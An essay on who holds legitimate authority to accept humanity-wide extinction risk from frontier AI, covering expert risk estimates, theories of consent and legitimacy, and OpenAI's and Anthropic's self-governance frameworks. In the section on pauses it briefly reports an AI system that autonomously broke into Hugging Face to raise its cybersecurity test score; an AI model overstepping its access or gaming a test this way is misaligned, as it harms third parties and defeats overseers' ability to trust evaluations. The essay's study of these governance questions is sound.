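# Who has authority to accept humanity-wide risk from advanced AI

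## What accepting a risk for everyone means, and who could do it

Extinction risk is the probability that an activity leads to the death of all human beings. Some companies that build advanced AI say their own work carries this risk, and they continue it. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, prepared to sell shares to the public in 2026 and warned investors in its prospectus that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in the filing of roughly 300 pages, including the possibility that the whole insurance industry could not cover the harm from an AI catastrophe. Anthropic also warned that its models' capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" matching safety measures (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines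 AI's extraordinary risks*). The company nonetheless stresses that it must keep releasing models to stay competitive, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (2026).

To accept a risk is to decide to go ahead with an activity while knowing or believing that it carries that risk. The belief need not be correct. A driver who thinks his brakes may fail but sets off with passengers anyway has accepted a risk for them, even if the brakes turn out to be sound. Similarly, a frontier developer, a company that builds the most capable AI models of its time, accepts a risk for everyone if it decides to build its next system while believing that the system has some chance of killing everyone.

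*Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (Häggström, 2025) also uses the example of a driver. A taxi reaches a bridge that has begun to lift, and the driver asks the family in the back whether he should try to jump the gap. The jump would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of a crash that kills everyone in the car. Häggström compares the driver to Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, who had to decide in August 2025 whether to release the model GPT-5. He grants that the cases differ. Nobody has a reliable probability for the AI case, and its possible benefits and harms are both vastly larger. The taxi driver also asks his passengers, whereas Altman had asked few or none of the eight billion people concerned.

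There is one precedent, from the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb in the 1940s. Its physicists wondered whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them investigated and found ignition very unlikely, though in their report, dated 1946, they still called further work "highly desirable". The first test had already taken place in July 1945. Physicists now know that the atmosphere could not have caught fire, but as Häggström points out, the people in charge did not know it then.

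### Size, worth and entitlement

People arguing about such choices tend not to separate the questions of how large the risk is, whether the benefits outweigh it, and who is entitled to decide.

The size of the risk is a matter of forecasting, and some forecasts are more accurate than others. Whether the risk is worth taking depends on what people stand to gain and lose, and on how they weigh it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest probability of extinction that a person would tolerate for the sake of advanced AI. He puts his own at 2%, reasoning that many other things threaten humanity and AI might save it from some of them.

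Häggström warns about applying the 2% figure one release at a time. A company that tolerates 2% for one model will presumably tolerate 2% for the next, and so will its rivals. If each release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, the chance of surviving *n* releases would be 0.98 to the power *n*, which falls below one half at the 35th release. Even at a one-in-a-million chance of extinction, the expected number of deaths is 8,000 (eight billion people times one millionth). Häggström gives that number serious weight but does not base a flat prohibition on it, because decision theorists have not settled how to treat tiny probabilities of enormous losses.

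Whether someone is entitled to take a risk on others' behalf is a separate question from whether the risk is worth taking. If the taxi passengers say no and the driver jumps the bridge anyway, they have a complaint even if the car lands safely and the five minutes were worth a 1% risk. If they say yes, they might be foolish, but they can't complain that nobody asked them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* makes the same distinction for democratic decisions, which a citizen can judge by whether the outcome is just or by whether the process treated everyone fairly.

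The questions are connected, though, when the risk is extremely small. Anyone who crosses a street runs some minute chance of starting a chain of events that ends in global catastrophe, and no one asks the world's permission to cross. Häggström would treat an AI model with a 10<sup>-30</sup> chance of ending civilization the same way. So whether a person thinks there is much to authorize depends on how large they think the risk is.

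### What developers and researchers estimate

In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science (research on making AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend), put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* (Maxwell, 2026) reported that he considered the risk from current systems low and that the figure concerns later ones. A colleague had just resigned, warning that the leading laboratories were "gambling with our lives" (quoted in Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?*, 2026). *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) gathered other estimates that week, as the magazine New Humanist had done in its Winter 2025 edition. Several of these estimates concern superintelligence, AI that greatly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive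 tasks.

| Who | Estimate | Of what | Where and when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic | 10–25% | A catastrophic outcome | Scribner, September 2026 |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Death of all humans within a decade | Maxwell, September 2026 |
| Geoffrey Hinton, AI pioneer and Nobel laureate | 10–20% | "Doom" | CNN, August 2026, cited by Scribner |
| Elon Musk, founder of xAI | About 20% | "Doom" | Scribner, September 2026 |
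| Roman Yampolskiy, AI safety researcher | 99.99% | "Doom" | Scribner, September 2026 |
| AI experts in a 2023 survey | 5% (median) | Extinction or permanent disempowerment within 100 years, if superintelligence arrives | New Humanist, Winter 2025 |
| Yann LeCun, AI pioneer | Well below 1% | "Doom" | New Humanist, Winter 2025 |

These figures do not all measure the same thing. "Doom" means literal extinction to some people, and to others the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society. Nolan gives Amodei's range as the probability that AI destroys humanity, while New Humanist gives the same range as the chance of things going "catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". No one has a method for getting the number right, either. Hinton told CNN that people who offer such probabilities, presumably including himself, are making a wild guess. Gold (2026),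 in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that the public will take a percentage from someone with Hubinger's title for an expert estimate, even though nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one.

LeCun considers an AI catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and other critics complain that talk of doomsday distracts from existing harms, such as lost jobs. People who think the risk is negligible can coherently say there is little to authorize. But a developer who believes the higher estimates cannot use that argument. An executive who puts the risk at 10% and goes ahead has accepted what he believes is a 10% risk.

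### Power and the right to decide

Frontier developers clearly have the power to make this choice, but it is less clear whether they have any right to make it. A mugger has only power over the person he robs. A man in a stolen police uniform who directs traffic has what political philosophers call *de facto* authority, since drivers obey him because they think he is an officer. Only a real officer has the right to direct them, which philosophers call legitimate authority. The political theorist Arthur Applbaum told Harvard Magazine that legitimacy means "genuinely having the moral right to rule".

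Legitimacy gives a body the right to decide for others, as distinct from the power to do so. Authorization is permission that makes an act rightful, given by someone entitled to give it. Authorization therefore depends on legitimacy. For example, a neighbour who tells you to take somebody else's car has not authorized you to take it.

Most philosophy of authority deals with commands and the duty to obey them. But a body that accepted extinction risk on behalf of humanity would only be permitting a developer to proceed, not commanding anyone. The United Nations Security Council gives this kind of permission when it authorizes a war. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it lifts a general prohibition on war for certain states without ordering any state to fight. The World Trade Organization similarly lets a state retaliate with tariffs that would normally break WTO agreements.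 For AI, the question is who, if anyone, could lift a prohibition on endangering everyone, assuming one exists.

Expertise does not give developers the authority to accept a risk for everyone. They may well know more about their systems than any outsider, but that makes them authorities only in the way a physicist is an authority on heat, in that they give others reasons to believe things. A doctor knows the odds of an operation far better than the patient does, but the patient still decides whether to have it. The philosopher David Estlund calls the inference from knowing better to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, applies this to the idea of AI systems that govern humans, and it applies equally to the humans who build AI systems.

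### Where the right might come from

One source of authority is consent, which is why a surgeon may cut a patient who has agreed to it. In the 17th century, John Locke built a theory of government on the same idea, arguing that nobody comes under another's political power without their own consent. David Hume replied that almost every actual state began in violence, so hardly anyone had been asked. Later philosophers tried to rescue the theory with hypothetical consent, meaning what people would agree to under ideal conditions. A. John Simmons, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), objects that hypothetical consent shows at most that an arrangement is morally defensible. In his view, only actual consent gives a particular state the right to rule.

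A democratic decision can bind people who opposed it. If the owners of the flats in a building vote to replace the roof, those who voted against it still have to pay their share. The reasoning is that people disagree but need a common decision, and an owner who refuses to pay claims a bigger say than everyone else. This reasoning also limits what a majority can do, because a majority that strips some members of their basic rights no longer treats them as equals and so loses its authority. Whether a majority may gamble with the lives of the minority depends on where that limit lies, and theorists of democracy have mostly drawn it with liberties such as speech and conscience in mind.

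Authority can also rest on good results. Hikers follow a mountain guide because she will get them down more safely than they would get themselves down. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued more generally that an authority is legitimate if people do better at what they already have reason to do by following its directives than by working things out alone. New Humanist finds AI leaders who trust themselves to build superintelligence safely and are certain that their rivals would not. A company with that attitude is relying on roughly this kind of argument. Rost notes that Raz's account needs people who can assess an authority's performance for themselves. Hikers can check how a guide's earlier parties fared, but no developer can have a track record with a danger that would leave no survivors. John Rawls and Jeremy Waldron worried that the utilitarian version of the argument, which looks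 to total happiness, convinces those who stand to gain but gives the losers no reason to go along.

Fair treatment is the remaining source. When two children want the last piece of cake, one can cut it and the other choose, and neither can say the arrangement favoured the other. People have reason to accept such a procedure, even when they dislike the result, because it gives each of them equal weight. Estlund objects that tossing a coin is also fair, yet few people would want to settle a grave public matter that way. A procedure probably needs something besides fairness, such as a reasonable chance of deciding well.

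### The candidates

Company boards come first because companies currently make the choice. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which legally obliges it to balance shareholders' interests with a stated public purpose. Its purpose is the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity", according to Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). The board must therefore consider humanity's benefit, but humanity has no vote. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* highlights the prospectus's warning that even voting shareholders may find it hard to replace directors. Amodei is also wary of companies in this role. In a January 2026 essay quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), he wrote that after authoritarian governments, "the next tier of risk is actually AI companies themselves".

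National governments have a better claim to represent people. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that by June 2026 Amodei was arguing for government to have the power to block dangerous AI and to make testing for the gravest risks mandatory. An elected government can point to a procedure in which its own citizens took part, but foreigners did not. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that foreigners usually owe a legitimate state no more than non-interference. That duty falls far short of an obligation to let the state risk their lives.

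Several states could act together, perhaps by treaty, to cover more of the people at risk. Their authority would then rest on the consent of states, but some governments do not represent their people, and weak states may sign under pressure from strong ones. United Nations bodies would cover even more people, and the Security Council already authorizes wars that would otherwise be prohibited.

Humanity might also decide directly. Häggström wants democratically legitimate collective consent, which he thinks would require elections with AI risk at the centre of the campaign and well-informed voters. The political theorist Arash Abizadeh argues that foreigners as well as citizens should have a say in how a state controls its border, because the border coerces the people it keeps out. People whom a foreign company exposes to a risk of death could make a similar claim, but no institution yet exists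 that could count their votes.

The last possibility is that no one has the authority to accept the risk for everyone. Simmons and other philosophical anarchists say that no existing state has a right to rule, because none has the actual consent of all its subjects. A body that claimed to answer for all of humanity would find such consent even harder to get. If no one can grant permission, developers have to stop if they need it, but if they don't, its absence doesn't affect what they may build.

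## How the decisions are made today, and the complaint that no one voted

Companies are building advanced AI without permission while people still argue over who could give it. In November 2025, CBS News reported in *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path* that Congress had passed no law requiring commercial developers to test their models for safety. The companies therefore largely police themselves. A year later, states were still leading on regulation, according to Lotz (2026) in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. California's law, for example, requires developers to report on catastrophic risks but not to get permission before taking them.

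### How a company approves its own model

OpenAI makes its decisions with the help of the Preparedness Framework, a document it wrote that sorts models by the harm they could make possible. A model with High capability could make an existing route to severe harm easier, so OpenAI requires safeguards before releasing it. If a model has Critical capability, meaning it could open a new route to severe harm, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

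At OpenAI, a group of senior employees called the Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and recommends approval, more testing or stronger protections. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, its leadership can approve or reject this advice, and a board committee oversees the decision. OpenAI (2025) explained in an update for the AI summit in Paris that the committee can hold back a release until its safety concerns are resolved. So OpenAI can stop a release at several points, but everyone with the power to do so is part of the company.

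OpenAI can also rewrite the rules. Its safety framework used to rule out releasing any model with more than a "medium risk". Fortune (2025) reported that under a new version, published in April 2025, OpenAI would consider releasing even a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. In August 2026 OpenAI was rewriting the framework again, because its model Astra had come close to the Critical threshold for hacking. That revision did not only loosen the rules. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) put the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the threshold. The model could find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* set out this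 finding and stronger safeguards for the release.

A restaurant could write its own hygiene code, inspect its own kitchen, and revise the code when a dish came close to failing it. The food might still be safe, but customers would have no say in how much risk was too much.

Anthropic works in a similar way under its Responsible Scaling Policy. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* (Williams and Freund) describes the version adopted in February 2026. Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report in which it assesses the danger from its models and explains why it is going ahead. Sometimes the explanation depends on marginal risk, the danger that a model adds to what rivals' models already pose. If a competitor already sells a model that can help someone make a poison, a second such model may add little danger. In those cases the report needs approval from the board and from the Long-Term Benefit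 Trust, a body of trustees meant to hold the company to its public mission. Since April 2026 the Trust has also been able to request an outside review of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic's version log (2026). The Trust is the nearest thing to an outside check in either company's procedure, but Anthropic created it, and the public does not choose its members.

These procedures amount to accepting a risk, because safeguards reduce a danger without removing it, and someone has to decide that what remains is low enough. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, has a section headed "Systemic risk acceptance determination". Anthropic's reports leave room for the company to call the risk from the whole industry unacceptably high and proceed anyway. Much of both frameworks concerns harms short of extinction, such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons, and a company can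 follow one without estimating the chance that everyone dies. But OpenAI's categories include loss of control over AI, and the same people decide whether to accept that risk.

### What the companies have said about their right to decide

In 2016 Altman told the New Yorker that OpenAI was looking for a way to let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board, as quoted in The New Atlantis' *Sam Altman Doesn't Want To Be Your AI King*. He explained that if he weren't involved, he would want to know why these people got to decide what happened to him.

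The world has not elected anyone to OpenAI's board. The philosopher Émile P. Torres, in Truthdig's *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, lists its members, who include Altman, a retired US Army general, a former president of Sony and Quora's chief executive. Torres concludes that Altman was lying. The evidence doesn't prove this, since people sometimes abandon plans they once meant to carry out, but OpenAI cannot claim authority from an elected board.

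Altman and two of his co-founders returned to the subject in OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (May 2023), writing that the most powerful systems "must have strong public oversight" and that people around the world should decide democratically on the "bounds and defaults" of AI. They admitted they did not know how to design such a process but said they planned to experiment. They also wanted an international authority, modelled on the agency that inspects nuclear facilities, with the power to audit the largest projects and restrict what they release.

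They had in mind a democratic decision about how AI systems should behave. But they decided for themselves whether to build superintelligence at all, arguing that it would lead to a much better world and that stopping it would be risky and difficult. Giving people a say in how AI systems behave does not mean those people have agreed to the risk of building superintelligence.

In a television interview in November 2025, Anderson Cooper of CBS asked Amodei who had elected him and Altman. "No one. Honestly, no one," Amodei replied (Rogelberg 2025, *'I'm deeply uncomfortable'*). He said he was uncomfortable with a few companies and a few people making these decisions, and that this was one reason he had always argued for regulation. He has continued to make the decisions while accepting the central fact in the complaint against him, that no one elected him.

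### Promises, pauses and protest in 2026

Until February 2026, Anthropic was publicly committed not to train or release models capable of causing catastrophe unless it could keep the risk acceptably low. Most readers took this to mean that it would pause if it had to. A new version of its policy dropped the commitment, effective 24 February. Anthropic argued that if it paused while others carried on, less responsible developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy had also given it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would trigger expensive protections or a pause.

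The commitment had been weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund, writing for the research organization GovAI, point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its protections if a rival was about to cross the same threshold without equivalent protections. They disliked the withdrawal of the commitment at first, and they still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. On balance, they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. That is a reasonable view of the policy's merits, but the episode also shows that Anthropic could withdraw a promise it had made to the public without the public's agreement.

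The companies can also choose to slow down. In July 2026 Altman said that a security breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. An AI system, acting autonomously, had broken into the company Hugging Face to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first and largest stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and to improve its alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company would extend it if necessary. Anthropic had also paused some launches. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on more capable ones.

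Six weeks matters in a race where, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But Anthropic set the length of the delay and will judge when its security and alignment are good enough to resume. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had raised this problem about earlier slowdowns, telling Fortune (2026) that the world needs predictable pacing that outsiders can verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

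Outsiders can protest. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares were due to start trading, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. It called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control. According to *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026), the organizers also say that Anthropic presents self-improving AI to investors as a core advantage, that it abandoned its pause commitment and that it lobbied to weaken safety bills.

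The signatories included AI safety researchers and people who want AI built as fast as possible, such as Guillaume Verdon, founder of the accelerationist movement e/acc. People with such different views are unlikely to agree on who should decide about superintelligence, and they do not call for a vote in their statement. They agree that Anthropic should not amass power "in the name of the greater good". The share sale went ahead anyway. Signing a statement can damage a company's reputation, but it gives the signatories no power over what the company trains.

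### The complaint

The philosopher Seth Lazar and the former White House adviser Alex Pascal made the democratic case early, in *Can Democracy Survive Artificial General Intelligence?* (2024). They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a system that can perform any human cognitive function at least as well as the median person. They observe that public debate has focused on guardrails, or rules to make the technology less harmful. Guardrails presuppose that someone will build it. Lazar and Pascal want a "democratic greenlight" first, an explicit decision by the public that it wants AGI at all.

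Their argument starts from the idea that in a democracy the people are sovereign and govern together as equals. AGI would change everyone's life profoundly, and its arrival is a choice, since societies have held back other technologies, such as human cloning. A few people at a few companies now make that choice. A board of directors cannot represent everyone whose life would change, however public-spirited its members are.

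It would not be enough for companies to consult the public, either. Lazar and Pascal distinguish democratic inputs from democratic control, because a company that invites input still sets the agenda and decides where input is welcome. Lazar and Pascal expect financial interests to determine that agenda once investors have put tens of billions of dollars into a company. They cite OpenAI's crisis of November 2023, when the board dismissed Altman and he returned within days.

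Lazar and Pascal worry mainly that even a perfectly safe AGI would be so good at governing that people would gradually hand government over to it. Their complaint therefore applies even to a developer who thinks the risk of extinction is zero. It is less clear whose approval that developer would need. Lazar and Pascal write about what democracies should allow, but a vote in one democracy would leave out most of the people affected.

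Torres makes a harsher version of the complaint, that OpenAI and Anthropic released these systems without asking people whether they wanted them, even while predicting that AI might destroy the world. Torres calls this "a form of tyranny". If a fertilizer company in Toronto announced that its new compound might spontaneously explode and kill everyone in North America, Torres argues, the authorities would rush to stop it. Torres thinks they should likewise shut down AI companies and put their chief executives on trial. The computer scientist Stuart Russell accuses governments of letting private companies play Russian roulette with everyone on Earth.

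The fertilizer example is persuasive because it relies only on what the executives believe. Torres simplifies those beliefs by presenting 25%, the top of Amodei's range for a catastrophe, as the chance that AI kills everyone. But authorities would stop the fertilizer company even if the risk were far lower. Torres's claim that the public would vote to end the whole enterprise is separate from the complaint that no one voted, because the companies would still have gone ahead without asking even if the public turned out to be in favour.

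The Statement on Superintelligence, which the nonprofit Future of Life Institute organized in 2025, responds to this complaint by calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and keep it under control, and until there was "strong public buy-in". The signatories include Prince Harry and Meghan Markle, the conservative commentator Steve Bannon, the former national security adviser Susan Rice and five Nobel laureates, according to Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban*. The organizers released a poll of American adults alongside the statement.

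The two conditions match the distinction between how large a risk is and who may accept it. The ban would stay if scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe but the public refused it, or if the public was enthusiastic but scientists thought it would kill people. The demand does not specify whose buy-in counts, how strong it must be or who would measure it. A large majority of Americans might satisfy one signatory, while another might insist on hearing from people in India and Nigeria.

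### No vote, no information, no exit, no compensation

People who say that nobody asked them may be objecting to several things, and a remedy for one can leave the others untouched.

The most familiar grievance is the lack of a vote. A legitimate procedure could in principle resolve it, even for those who lost. But a vote means little to people who do not know what they are voting on, so the lack of information is a separate grievance. It is also the grievance that the companies have done the most to address. Anthropic's Risk Reports cover some models that it uses only internally, and Williams and Freund know of no other frontier developer that explains its decisions to proceed in such a structured way. They also note that Anthropic sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact. Anthropic has since begun working with outside evaluators who have access much like an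 employee's, which should make its reports easier to trust.

Many everyday risks are acceptable without a vote because people can avoid them. Torres imagines the head of McDonald's announcing a 25% chance that everyone who eats its burgers will drop dead, but customers could still eat somewhere else. Nobody can opt out of an extinction risk. Torres recommends boycotting AI, which might cost the companies money, but people who have never used a chatbot would still die in an extinction.

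Compensation makes some imposed risks easier to justify. A factory that may poison a river can carry insurance and pay the farmers downstream. After human extinction, no one would be left to pay or receive compensation. A company could pay people in advance for bearing the risk, as employers pay extra for dangerous work, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic does this for the public. OpenAI's founders instead promised enormous economic growth and a better quality of life. Those benefits might reach almost everyone if things go well, but shareholders stand to gain more than a farmer in Bolivia who bears the same risk of death.

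### What the companies reply

The companies answer that they have asked for rules. OpenAI proposed an international authority in 2023. In June 2026 Anthropic suggested a global mechanism for slowing or pausing AI development, and some of its senior leaders later signed a letter calling for coordination on the pace of AI. The signatories asked for government support for an international effort to develop the tools for such pacing (quoted in AI Futures Project, *How to pace the US frontier*). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators, limit how fast AI improves itself, and control the pace of the most advanced work.

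Critics doubt that the companies mean it. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who also signed the November statement against Anthropic, told Scientific American that he did not consider the June proposal a genuine call to slow down (*Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced*). LeCun suspects Anthropic of using frightening studies to get rules that would eliminate open-source competitors. Williams and Freund are more sympathetic, but argue that a company that blames its choices on the lack of regulation should lobby for regulation harder than Anthropic does.

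Even a sincere request for regulation would not supply the missing permission. A driver who campaigns for driving tests in a country that has none is still driving without a licence, though he can fairly reply that he didn't dodge the test, because there is nowhere to take it.

The companies also say that abstaining would only hand the decision to others. OpenAI's founders argued in 2023 that stopping superintelligence would take something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. Amodei calls a halt "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. He also believes a careful company at the front can move the industry towards safer practices, because rivals copy whatever attracts staff and customers. If he is right, Anthropic's participation makes the world safer.

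This argument might show that going ahead is the least bad option available to Anthropic. But it depends on the company's own forecast of what its rivals would do, and Amodei concedes that being ahead also speeds up the field. Every developer that trusts itself more than its competitors can make the same argument, so all of them may continue even if each would prefer that all stopped. And even if going ahead is right, it doesn't follow that anyone authorized the risk.

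Amodei's remaining reply is that the danger depends on how people build AI, and that the right choices can make it "very small". He rejects the picture of AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster. If Anthropic ever stopped believing that safe AI was possible, he writes, it would stop. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, disagrees about what the right choices are. He and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. They would pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate that agreement, resuming only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. If the risk were small enough, there would be little to authorize, but for now Anthropic decides whether it is that small.

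## The moral argument that imposing extinction risk needs consent

Many critics believe that AI companies wrong people simply by exposing them to a risk of extinction, whether or not anyone dies. The argument behind this belief has four premises:

1. Each person has a claim that others not kill them.
2. Anyone who exposes a person to a serious chance of death infringes that claim, even if the person survives.
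3. The infringement is wrong unless the person consents or there is a strong justification for it.
4. Developers who believe their work carries a serious risk of extinction have neither consent nor a strong justification.

If all four are true, those developers are already wronging nearly everyone alive.

### Risking a death and causing one

Almost everyone accepts that people have a claim against being killed, with exceptions such as self-defence. Utilitarians, who judge acts by the total welfare they produce, may not talk about claims, but they still count deaths. A 2% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 160 million expected deaths. A utilitarian would ask whether the benefits outweigh those deaths, and would not treat consent as essential.

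AI developers don't intend to kill anyone, but carelessness can be wrong too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) compares throwing a brick from a tall building onto someone with throwing one off without checking whether anyone is below. A person who doesn't check is not a murderer, but he has done something wrong even if nobody is below.

It is harder to explain what is wrong with a risk that never leads to harm. *Dominating Risk Impositions* (Maheshwari and Nyholm, 2022) discusses a friend who plays Russian roulette on you while you sleep. The gun doesn't fire and you never find out. *On the Harm of Imposing Risk of Harm* (Maheshwari, 2021) examines one popular explanation, that the risk is itself a harm. The philosopher John Oberdiek instead compares imposing a risk to laying a trap in someone's path, which takes away a safe route even if the person never steps in it.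 Whoever lays the trap also claims an authority over the other person's life that belongs to that person. Oberdiek's explanation fits AI developers well, because the complaint against them is largely that they are deciding something that isn't theirs to decide.

The strongest reply to this argument is that people impose small risks on strangers all the time. Making toast could start a fire that kills a neighbour, and driving through a town slightly raises the chance of death for everyone who lives there. In 1974 the philosopher Robert Nozick asked how slight a probability of harm could be and still violate someone's rights. If any probability is enough, nobody may drive or make toast. Philosophers call this the paralysis problem.

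*A Right Against Risk Imposition and the Problem of Paralysis* (2016) considers two ways out of the paralysis problem: setting a threshold below which a risk violates nobody's rights, or counting every risk as an infringement but requiring compensation. The paper finds serious practical problems with both, and concludes that paralysis seems fatal to a right against risk unless someone can say where the threshold lies. Nozick doubted that a threshold could be principled. People who believe in rights think that stealing even a penny violates them, so it is odd to ignore small probabilities but not small thefts. *Probability, Normalcy, and the Right Against Risk Imposition* (Smith 2024) reports that many philosophers accept the right anyway, and tries to solve the puzzles by rethinking what risk is.

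The argument therefore works only for serious risks, and people can disagree about which risks are serious. But some cases are clear. According to the encyclopedia entry *Risk Ethics*, most people think it unacceptable to drive with a 1 in 10 chance of running over a pedestrian, but acceptable if the chance is 1 in 1 billion. A developer who puts the risk of extinction at 10% can't defend imposing it by pointing out that everyday activities also impose small risks on others.

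### What one person's consent covers

Häggström's taxi driver at least asks the family in the back seat before he jumps the bridge. If they understand the 1% chance of a fatal crash and agree, they accept that risk for themselves, but they cannot accept it for the crew of the ship waiting to pass through, whom the car might hit if it fell. Similarly, an AI company's investors, staff and customers can accept a risk for themselves but not for people who have nothing to do with the company.

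Häggström argues that every difference between the driver's choice and Altman's gives Altman more reason for caution. The lack of permission clearly does, but it is less clear that the higher stakes do, because the possible benefits are greater too. Suppose one of the passengers is having a heart attack and the only hospital is across the bridge. A 1% risk might then be worth taking, even if the driver has no time to ask permission. So the argument has to allow for a strong justification as well as consent.

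Häggström asks for collective democratic consent instead of the informed consent used in medicine, which is agreement given freely by a person who understands what is at stake and could refuse. He doubts that informed consent carries over to large engineering projects, because giving every affected person a veto would prohibit nearly all of them.

Aaronson introduced the term "Faust parameter" in February 2023, while he was working on safety at OpenAI. *Should GPT exist?* defines it as the highest probability of existential catastrophe that a person would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, which is narrower than Häggström's definition. Aaronson gave his own figure as 2%. Some readers took this for a forecast, but he explained in a follow-up, *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, that he meant only the risk he would accept.

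A mountaineer may accept a 2% chance of dying to reach a summit, but she may not tie a stranger to her rope and drag him up with her, however good the view. The stranger may not care about views, or he may have children to raise. Similarly, Aaronson cares a great deal about quantum gravity and the nature of consciousness, but someone else might not accept any risk of extinction to learn about them. If a developer goes ahead at a 2% risk, that person is exposed to that risk too. Aaronson was describing his own curiosity and did not claim that his number entitled anyone to act on it. A developer who relied on such a number would need a further reason why it should apply to everyone else.

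### Imposing a risk without asking

Because nobody can ask a whole town before driving through it, philosophers have looked for other conditions that make a risk permissible.

Nozick considered letting people cross one another's boundaries as long as they pay compensation. But people would fear some acts, such as assault, even if they knew they would be compensated, which is a reason to prohibit those acts outright. He also thought society may owe compensation to people disadvantaged by a ban on risky activities, such as someone with epilepsy who is not allowed to drive.

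Since nobody could pay compensation after an extinction, Nozick's approach seems to favour prohibition. Paying people in advance counts as a purchase only if they can refuse. Someone who takes your car and leaves a cheque on the drive hasn't bought it from you. If governments banned the most dangerous AI work, they might owe compensation to people who lost their livelihoods, but that would not be a reason to let the work continue.

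Contractualists hold that an act is permissible if it follows principles that no one could reasonably reject. They disagree about whether to consider people's objections before or after the outcome is known. Suppose a city of a million people builds a railway knowing that an accident will almost certainly kill one resident eventually. Before the accident, each resident faces a one-in-a-million chance of death and gets a railway in return, so nobody has much to object to. After the accident, the victim's family can object that the city sacrificed their daughter for shorter commutes.

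Philosophers including James Lenman and Johann Frick favour judging a risk by people's prospects beforehand. Judging it afterwards takes the victim more seriously, but seems to forbid many useful activities that most people consider permissible. *The Luckless and the Doomed* (2018) grants this problem but still defends judging afterwards as viable.

The two approaches differ less when the risk is extinction. The railway is almost harmless to any given resident but almost certain to kill someone. If an AI system has a 2% chance of causing extinction, each person's chance of dying in it is the same as the chance that anyone does, because everyone would die together. So each person has a serious objection whether contractualists look at prospects or at victims. But people who would benefit from AI could also object to a ban, such as a woman with an incurable cancer whose drug an AI system might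 discover sooner. Contractualists compare objections one person at a time, and her near-certain death might outweigh another person's 2% chance of dying. To justify the risk on her behalf, though, a developer would have to explain why finding the drug requires a system that could kill everyone.

Hansson (2003) proposes another condition in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance*. On his view, exposing a person to a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. He generalizes from exchanges like driving, where drivers endanger one another and each gets to drive in return. People needn't exchange the same kind of risk; a woman who never drives, for example, still benefits from ambulances and delivery vans.

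AI development is a much less equal exchange, because a handful of companies can impose an extinction risk on everyone else and hardly anyone can impose a comparable risk on them. It could still meet Hansson's condition if AI made nearly everyone's life longer or better, including the lives of people who never use it. The companies hope it will, but that hope does not yet make the system fair, and no institution guarantees the people who bear the risk a share of what AI produces.

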